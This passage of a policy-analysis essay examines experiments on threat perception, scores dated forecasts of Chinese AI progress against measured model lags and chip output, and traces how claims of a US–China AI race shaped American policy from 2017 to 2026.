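Analyses disagree about the effect of perspective-taking. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which uses data from earlier American and Chinese surveys and experiments, finds that it reduced support for escalation, but that little of this effect came from changes in how people saw the security dilemma. Nationalism was a more consistent predictor of hawkish views. The average effect of perspective-taking is therefore uncertain, though it clearly can't be relied on to reduce hawkishness. Abbe recommends that officials seek out information about the rival and test their assumptions against it instead of relying on imagination.

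Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, report the clearest null result. In early 2020 and again in mid-2023, they surveyed Americans and Chinese and prompted them to consider one of the factors that theorists expect to reduce fear: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, or the fact that each side's actions threaten the other. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

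This result does not refute Jervis, who was writing about the weapons states actually have. A sentence in a survey is a much weaker influence than a change in a rival's arsenal. But the result suggests that governments can't talk the public out of fear just by explaining the theory.

### Describing the rivalry

People can inflate a threat without false numbers by describing a relationship as more hostile than it is. *War or Peace?* (2017) tested whether such descriptions change what people do when money is at stake. In its first study, 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students played the button game against one another, seeing only their opponent's national flag. Chinese and Japanese students struck foreigners more often than compatriots, and people who saw relations between two countries as more competitive struck more often. In the earlier Japanese experiments, however, dividing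 students into arbitrary groups, in one case by their taste in paintings, had made no significant difference.

In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 127 American adults to watch CNN interviews in which experts described economic ties with China more positively or more negatively. The positive version reduced strikes against Chinese players but not against Japanese ones. The negative version made viewers angrier about China's rise, which led to more strikes against Chinese players. The first study also let players who had struck switch to a second button that cost both players the same small amount. This option removed the danger without ruining the other player, so it helped distinguish defensive strikes from aggressive ones. The researchers concluded that most strikes were defensive.

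This is good evidence that an alarming description can produce a hostile response, which is the second of the four links. But the study was small, and nobody told the viewers anything false.

Few comparable experiments seem to exist on AI. In an early one, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, GovAI tested messages about an AI arms race on the American public and concluded that warnings about the dangers of a race need to explain the policy trade-offs. GovAI also cited a 2018 estimate that China's AI capability was about half of America's, and proposed that researchers test how accurate information about the two countries affects opinion. Such a test would come close to measuring the effect of threat inflation.

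Short messages can also change opinions about AI policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly varied what 2,142 Americans read about AI's effect on the environment. A positive description reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. An appeal to competition with China might have a similar effect, but it might also frighten people into wanting more control over AI.

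Most of the recent evidence comes from polls. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports support for American dominance, and in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 per cent thought American leadership in AI was not too important or not at all important. Yet in an April 2026 poll, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. People can value leadership and still be unwilling to sacrifice safety for it. Because everybody in a poll hears the same question, there is no comparison group that heard nothing about China, so these polls can't show how much mentioning China changed the answers.

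Support for arms control can also survive strong counterarguments. In summer 2025, CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Afterwards, 74 per cent favoured the treaty, down from 81 per cent in 2024.

### From students to officials

These results matter for arms races only if the officials who decide how many missiles to build react in similar ways to students and voters. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. Much of the gap in their political attitudes comes from who the elites are rather than from their expertise. This finding is a good reason not to dismiss survey experiments, but the comparison covers many topics besides arming against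 a rival.

Officials also decide in groups. In three large experiments, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish policies. In another experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. The intelligence agencies behaved somewhat like this when they lowered their estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles more slowly than the evidence justified, though they also had bureaucratic reasons to be slow.

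Some evidence comes from officials. Like the Israeli public, members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, took costly signals of an adversary's resolve seriously, but they disagreed about how credible the signals were. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained the disagreement better than their military or political experience did. *The Damocles Delusion* supports its experiments on power and threat with a survey of Russian elites and an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials. Both show that the pattern exists outside the laboratory, but neither used random assignment, so they are weaker evidence that power causes it.

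Even if officials think like everyone else, they work under different conditions from players in these experiments. A player in the button game has seconds to act and cannot talk to the opponent, whereas McNamara had months to revise his missile plans, staff who disagreed with him and a Congress to satisfy. More time could let a government discover its mistake, as satellites helped the US government do in 1961, but it also lets armed services and companies build support for a programme. None of these games includes a player who profits from selling the rockets.

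## Forecasts of Chinese AI progress compared with what happened

American beliefs about Chinese AI come from real forecasts, which may be right, unlike the false beliefs about a rival that experimenters can plant. Researchers can test these forecasts too, using Wohlstetter's method of comparing dated forecasts with later counts, but nobody agrees on what to count because AI has no obvious equivalent of a missile launcher.

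### Forecasts since 2017

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, summarised the Chinese government's AI plan for a Washington audience by saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030 (transcript in CNAS, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017). He overstated the plan's goal for 2025, which was to reach a world-leading level in only some AI technologies. Asked for his own view, Schmidt said he expected the American lead to continue for five years, by which time the two countries might "possibly" be level. When OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later, no Chinese company had anything comparable.

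Others expected too little of China. CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) describes people in the military and Silicon Valley who scoffed at China's AI plan.

By February 2021 Schmidt was telling a Senate committee that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses 'urgency' in countering China on artificial intelligence*. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its *Final Report Executive Summary* of March 2021, the commission used the Cold War phrase "window of vulnerability" and wrote that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". The Washington Times (2021) quotes the commission's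 judgement that China was already a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications.

Nicolas Chaillan resigned as the Pentagon's first chief software officer in protest at the slow pace of change. In October 2021 he said the United States had no "fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years and that the outcome was "already a done deal". Insurance Journal (2021) reported his claim alongside unnamed Western intelligence assessments that China was likely to dominate AI and several other technologies within about a decade. The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) rejected Chaillan's claim within days.

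The US intelligence agencies' public Annual Threat Assessments are less useful for scoring, because they deal more with China's goals than with when it will reach them. In the 2025 edition, the agencies described a Chinese strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That description could be accurate even if the strategy fails.

AIM's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reports that by May 2024 Schmidt thought the United States was two to three years ahead and China was struggling with a shortage of advanced chips. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes an interview, apparently from late 2024, in which he said "I'm now wrong", because new Chinese models had caught up or come very close.

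In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

Forecasts made in 2026 differed on whether the gap between Chinese AI models and their rivals would narrow or widen. In July, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought a new Chinese model could narrow it within "weeks". In November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

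### Measuring a lag in months

Most recent comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the best of them are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

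The lag depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it grew by a day every day afterwards because no better open model appeared. If a company released a model every 100 days, each 64 days behind at launch, its lag would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot's customers could use the model online from 23 October, and using that date gives a lag of 52 days.

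The choice of test makes a bigger difference. The research group Epoch AI collects its findings in *Open-weight models*, and Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| What the test covers | Lag of the best open models | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
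| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Judging furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

One likely reason for the longer lags is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on popular public tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train on. Private tests probably better predict how a model will handle unfamiliar work. Even so, AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since shrunk.

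These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they only roughly compare China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi. A Chinese company might have a better closed model, which would make the national gap smaller. But American companies may have better models that they haven't released, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026, put American laboratories' lead at six to nine months. The three-month figure is therefore best read as the gap between publicly available products.

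### Chips, compute and use

China is much further behind in compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of the 5.9 million that Nvidia, the leading American designer, will make. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, and Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

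Estimates of total national compute show a smaller gap. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine. These ratios are presumably smaller because China also uses Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, while Epoch's comparison covers only one year's output from two companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that H100-equivalents measure only a chip's peak speed. Epoch thinks they overstate the performance of Huawei's chips because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

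*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the best view of a single Chinese site. Cottier and Bye, working for Epoch, bought satellite photographs of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and used the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held. They estimated the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

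The 90 per cent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the site could have about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will reach only 141,000 in early 2028. But one site can't show how much compute China has in total, and China and the United States may spread their chips among data centres differently.

People can also exaggerate China's weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. But on Epoch's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times what Nvidia is making this year. CFR is probably right that Huawei can't close the gap by 2027, but its calculation seems to greatly overstate the gap.

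The compute shortage limits how many people Chinese companies can serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of compute. But Moonshot planned to release the weights, which would let other companies run the model on their own chips. A Chinese model can therefore spread much further than Chinese compute would allow. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are competing in other areas, partly because of their constraints. In some of these, such as face recognition, Schmidt already thought in 2021 that China was well ahead.

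### DeepSeek's surprise

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It followed OpenAI's first reasoning model surprisingly quickly. By Raschka's measure R1 was 130 days behind, which is the time since OpenAI released that model in September 2024. The newsletter Interconnects points out that DeepSeek switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. Anyone who still believed that China was two or three years behind had good reason to be shocked.

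The American investor Marc Andreessen went much further, calling R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison was apt in a way he may not have intended, because both were real achievements that were easy to read too much into. Americans wrongly inferred from Sputnik that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles. R1 did not bring China level with the United States. Llama 3.1, an open model that the American company Meta had released six months earlier, was only 71 days behind the frontier at launch.

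R1's low cost was partly real. Epoch described it at the time as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. But the widely repeated training figure of less than $6 million covered only the final training run of the underlying model, V3, and left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* adds that R1 had little economically valuable use.

R1 also did not show that China could do without advanced chips. A year later, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down the prospect of catching up, citing the shortage of compute as one reason.

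R1 also shows how quickly a measured lag can become obsolete. On the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, V3 was 9.8 months behind when it appeared in December 2024, the widest gap in the index's record. *How far behind are open models* finds the smallest gap around the time of R1, a month later. The two analyses use different tests, but both results are believable because R1 added a new method that V3 lacked.

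Schmidt's May 2024 estimate of a two-to-three-year gap looks less foolish given when open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023. SemiAnalysis found that they did not do so until July 2024, so on those tests they were more than a year behind when he spoke. His estimate was still too high, but his larger mistake was expecting such a gap to last.

Unlike a hidden missile base, DeepSeek's progress toward R1 was publicly visible, though few people outside the field were paying attention. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and published V3 in December, and Schmidt had apparently withdrawn his estimate by then.

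### What outsiders can see

In 1960, American analysts could follow Soviet missile tests but not missile production. Analysts today can examine the models Chinese companies release but cannot see how many chips China has. If Moonshot exaggerated the abilities of its Kimi model, thousands of people could download it and find out, whereas Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles took years to disprove. But outsiders cannot test models that companies keep private, and testing the released ones does not show what the Chinese government intends to do with AI.

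Figures for Chinese chip production still differ widely. Epoch estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times the upper limit Kessler gave Congress. Kessler's underestimate is proportionally about as large as American agencies' 1960 overestimate of how many launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1963.

Part of the difference may come from how capacity was defined. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as referring to "production capacity", and Huawei relied heavily in 2025 on parts from Taiwan and South Korea that it had stockpiled or smuggled. If he meant what China could make without those parts, his figure was less wrong. He was also defending export controls to sceptical lawmakers, and a low figure made the controls look effective. But he also warned Congress that China was catching up quickly, which he would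 have been unlikely to stress if he only wanted to reassure them.

Cottier and Bye's method resembles the floor-space calculation behind the bomber gap, but they avoided one of its mistakes. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, and a count based on floor space would have included them all. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. They also looked for moving fans and water vapour to check that the other buildings were in use. Their weakest step is estimating the number of chips, which they based on estimated sales and an assumed four-month delay before installation.

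### Which way the errors lean

The table gives scores for these forecasts and for one in *Prediction* by Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword. Dborin extrapolated a benchmark trend to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

| Date | Forecast or estimate | Measure | What happened | Verdict on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
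| Nov 2017 | Schmidt: possibly level in five years | General ability | No Chinese equal to ChatGPT in November 2022 | Overestimated |
| Feb 2021 | Schmidt: one or two years behind | General ability | No agreed measure for 2021 | Can't be scored |
| Mar 2021 | National Security Commission: could lead within a decade | Leadership in AI | United States ahead in 2026 | Due in 2031 |
| Oct 2021 | Western intelligence: likely to dominate in about a decade | Leadership in AI | United States ahead in 2026 | Due around 2031 |
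| Oct 2021 | Chaillan: race already lost | Leadership in AI | United States ahead in 2026 | Overestimated so far |
| May 2024 | Schmidt: two to three years behind | Models | R1 130 days behind in January 2025 | Underestimated |
| June 2025 | Kessler: at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 | Chip output | About 800,000 | Underestimated |
| Undated | Dborin: open models level on 3 December 2026 | Models | 93 days behind | Overestimated |
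| July 2026 | Analysts: gap could narrow within "weeks" | Models | 64 days in November, 93 in December | Too vague |
| Undated | CFR: Huawei can't close the gap by 2027 | Chip output | Under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 | On course |
| Nov 2026 | Ahmed: up to nine months behind | Models | About three months in December | Not yet due |

Of the five clear errors, three overestimated China and two underestimated it. The errors may follow a pattern over time, with forecasts too high before ChatGPT and too low in 2024 and 2025. This would resemble the swing from the missile gap's overestimates to the later underestimates that Wohlstetter found, but five cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

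The five aren't independent either, since Schmidt made two of them, one in each direction, and chaired the commission behind another row of the table. A different selection could easily change the balance. The table is missing some early underestimates because the people who scoffed at China's plan in 2017 left no dated numbers to score. Journalists also had more reason to report that the race was lost than that China was about a year behind, but after R1, writers had a reason to look for people who had underestimated China. The table includes none of the classified estimates that officials used.

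A fairer test would choose the forecasters and the measure in advance and score everything they published, as Wohlstetter did with the Defense Secretaries' statements. Even that test would need years to compare the two sides fairly, because their claims can't be checked at the same time. Claims that China is behind usually concern the present, and a single new model can refute them within months. Predictions of Chinese dominance tend to concern a date a decade or more away, and some are conditional. The commission's warning applied only if trends did not change, and the United States has since restricted China's access to advanced chips. If China is still behind in 2031, the commission's defenders can say that the warning worked.

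## How American AI policy has used forecasts about China

A wrong forecast of Chinese AI can feed an arms race only if people act on it. American officials have cited competition with China as a reason to restrict chip sales, to resume them, to build data centres faster and to avoid regulating new models. In some cases a belief about China seems to have changed the policy, while in others officials or companies used it to argue for something they already wanted.

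### The claim that race talk creates the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for descriptions that would encourage cooperation. They thought the race language had some basis, since research groups were already competing for scarce talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead in AI.

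Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", concluding that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He thinks the story could also be self-fulfilling, because if American leaders race in the belief that China is racing, Chinese leaders who had no such plan will have a reason to race too.

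He accepts part of the other side's theory, however. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he finds it plausible that AI will eventually let whoever leads keep the lead indefinitely. He disagrees mainly about what China is trying to do.

In November 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely compared the AI race to the missile gap. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he argued that claims without evidence were again driving policy. But the missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviets had, a question that satellite photographs could settle. Lovely was mostly disputing whether China was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and satellite photographs can't settle that.

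### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He expected AI to take over AI research, and progress then to be so fast that a lead of a few months could be decisive. He thought the leader could then defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, and that a dictatorship with that power might last forever. He also thought a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use some of that time for safety research. Once it was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

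This argument does not require China to be ahead, or even to be racing yet. Aschenbrenner was warning about what China could do "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised, so showing that China has no Manhattan Project doesn't refute him.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said some authoritarian governments had already used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

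If a Chinese lead would be bad enough, even a small chance of it could justify racing. Suppose it would do 100 units of harm, and racing adds 5 units of expected harm by making accidents more likely. If racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 to 3 per cent, it prevents 7 units of expected harm, which is more than it adds. But if American racing also persuades China to race, the chance might fall only to 6 per cent, and racing would then prevent 4 units of expected harm while adding 5. People who agree on how bad a Chinese lead would be can therefore still disagree about racing, because they expect different reactions from China.

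*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions several of Aschenbrenner's other assumptions. China might start a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence, an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and an American government might not care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose comment Lovely reprinted, asked what the United States would do with a one-year lead, since China would by then know that AGI was possible and would have strong reason to catch up.

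In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed, that developing AGI faster could stabilize relations between rival powers. The contributors disagree about whether the race itself is more dangerous than the uncertain period before AGI arrives.

### Chip controls

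In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department said it acted because China used such chips for modern weapons and surveillance.

Some of the officials behind the controls had long worried about advanced AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing a WIRED report, credits the key work to people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021.

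A CSET essay explains why chips looked like the right target. It reduces AI competition to data, algorithms and computing power, the first two of which, by its account, were already getting a lot of attention from policymakers. It also acknowledges that talk of an AI arms race often went beyond the technical reality.

Beliefs about China clearly changed this policy, since nobody would design controls against a country without some belief about it. But officials need not have overestimated China. Chip controls work best against a rival that is behind and depends on imports, so an official who accurately judged China to be weak could also have supported them. Commercial interest is a poor explanation, because the controls reduce American chipmakers' sales. Nvidia has called them "misguided", though Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants them tightened.

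The administration's concern about AGI grew after ChatGPT's release. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every move by President Biden's senior officials "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". According to The Wire China, the wish to stay ahead in AGI also partly motivated a later rule limiting access to American technology worldwide.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

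In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI. He found only a few mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that America build it. He also found basic errors, including references to a non-existent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". Lovely did not rule out that China was racing, but he said the commission had not shown it.

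Lovely's own evidence about China is weaker. He points out that China's 2017 plan set a 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for its AI industry, which suggests ordinary industrial growth rather than a plan to transform the world. But Chinese officials set that target five years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what their successors wanted in 2024.

Claims of a Chinese Manhattan Project were not new. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". DARPA's director had used Japan's Fifth Generation project in much the same way in 1983.

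Some of the people who had warned most loudly about China opposed the commission's idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In March he joined Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in arguing against such a project. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they argued that China might retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, rather than accept permanent inferiority.

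### Opposite policies for the same race

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, then said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order. But Trump had promised before taking office to undo Biden's AI rules, so R1 can't have caused the decision.

That July, the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It contained more than 90 policy actions, including removing regulations, speeding up the construction of data centres, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government. At the launch, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", according to CIO Dive.

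The plan compared the contest to the space race. A Lawfare article objects that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. Without such an endpoint, policymakers can use the race to justify urgency indefinitely.

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) says the administration also angered national security experts by resuming the sale of some Nvidia chips to China. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with conditions. Sacks thought America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Selling chips to China seems perverse if the race is to build AGI first.

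Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China to beat it in AI, and Trump's officials allowed some of those sales for the same stated purpose. Belief in a race with China therefore can't explain either policy by itself. The choice also depended on whether officials expected AGI soon and which companies they listened to. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's AI advisers, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

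### The order Trump postponed

In spring 2026 the administration considered asking AI companies to show the government their most powerful models before release. It did so because of an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding weaknesses in software that in April the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them.

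Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He said America was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*).

Reporters heard several other explanations:

- A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", as Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) recounts.
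- Semafor attributed the decision to pressure from Sacks, who had left his White House post, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk denied it and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign.
- Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend.

These explanations are compatible, and one person can have several motives. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks thinks regulation would hurt American technology companies and also sees a potentially existential race with China.

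Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) identifies one important change, a cut from 90 days to 30 in the maximum period for the government to examine a model before its wider release. The arrangement was voluntary in both versions. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by crediting America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The objections, whatever their motive, delayed the order by twelve days and may have shortened the review by up to two months.

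Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind America's best in early 2026. At worst, a 90-day review of every American release would have cut that lead in public products to about one month, and a 30-day review would have cut it to three. The actual delay could have been shorter, because companies could have run their own safety tests during the review, and they could still have used the model for their own research. The delay also would not have grown from one model to the next. Trump's concern about losing the lead therefore had some basis if the lead that mattered was in products on sale, but much less if it was in research or military power.

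The episode also bears on Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead would give America room to be careful. In May 2026 America had a lead, and its president cited it as a reason not to sign a voluntary safety review. But he signed a shorter one within two weeks, so the lead did not rule out caution altogether.

### Guardrails and a task force

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration saw superintelligence as a security matter, but it leaves unclear whether the task force was meant to speed up the technology or contain it.

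In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. This was a much looser condition than the one he set in May, when he objected to anything that might get in the way of the American lead. A country several months ahead could accept quite strict rules before it fell far behind. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His stated limit on regulation was still its effect on competition with China, but he had not settled how much regulation that allowed.

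### Studies of race language

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced the argument that America is in an AI race with China through advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings from 2017 to 2026, and compared it with what each speaker wanted. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind Chinese companies. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for AI training.

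These examples show that companies use China to argue for policies that benefit them, but they don't show how often this works. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But this clearly failed at least once, in 2025, when supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would otherwise lose to China and Congress still did not enact the ban. A proper test would require listing every major AI proposal, recording whether its supporters or opponents cited China, and comparing the results.

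The researchers also have a position in the debate. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that the article describes as influencing Biden's policy. The article discloses its own funding and mentions those grants.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines official statements, hearings and company filings, and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri thinks the sacrifice would not work, partly because leads disappear too quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But someone who favours racing could use the same figure to argue that America has no time to spare.

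The AI Now Institute calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it attracts government support. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) examines anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in discussions of an AI arms race. Such rhetoric could make China seem more threatening even without false claims about chips or models.

### Policies the forecast changed

One rough test of whether a belief about China changed a policy is to ask whether officials would still have wanted the policy if they had thought China was ten years behind.

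| Decision | Stated reason involving China | Other likely motives | Did a belief about China change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | China uses chips for weapons and surveillance | Few | Yes, though not necessarily an overestimate |
| Manhattan Project proposal, November 2024 | China is racing to AGI | Hard to tell | Probably, but it was only a recommendation |
| End of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | R1 shows a close race | Earlier promise to deregulate | No: Sacks gave this reason afterwards |
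| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | America must win | Deregulation and help for industry | Some parts, perhaps, but it mostly justified them |
| Chip sales to China, from 2025 | China should depend on American technology | Nvidia's sales | Unclear |
| Postponed order, May 2026 | A review could endanger the lead | Dislike of regulation, lobbying | Possibly |
| Signed order, June 2026 | America must stay ahead | Fear of AI-assisted hacking | Not the order itself, but possibly the shorter review |

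Officials' descriptions of China also changed while the policy they recommended often stayed the same. Sacks defended deregulation in January 2025 because the race was close, and Trump resisted regulation in May 2026 because America was ahead. If every estimate of China leads to the same policy, the estimate probably doesn't determine the policy.

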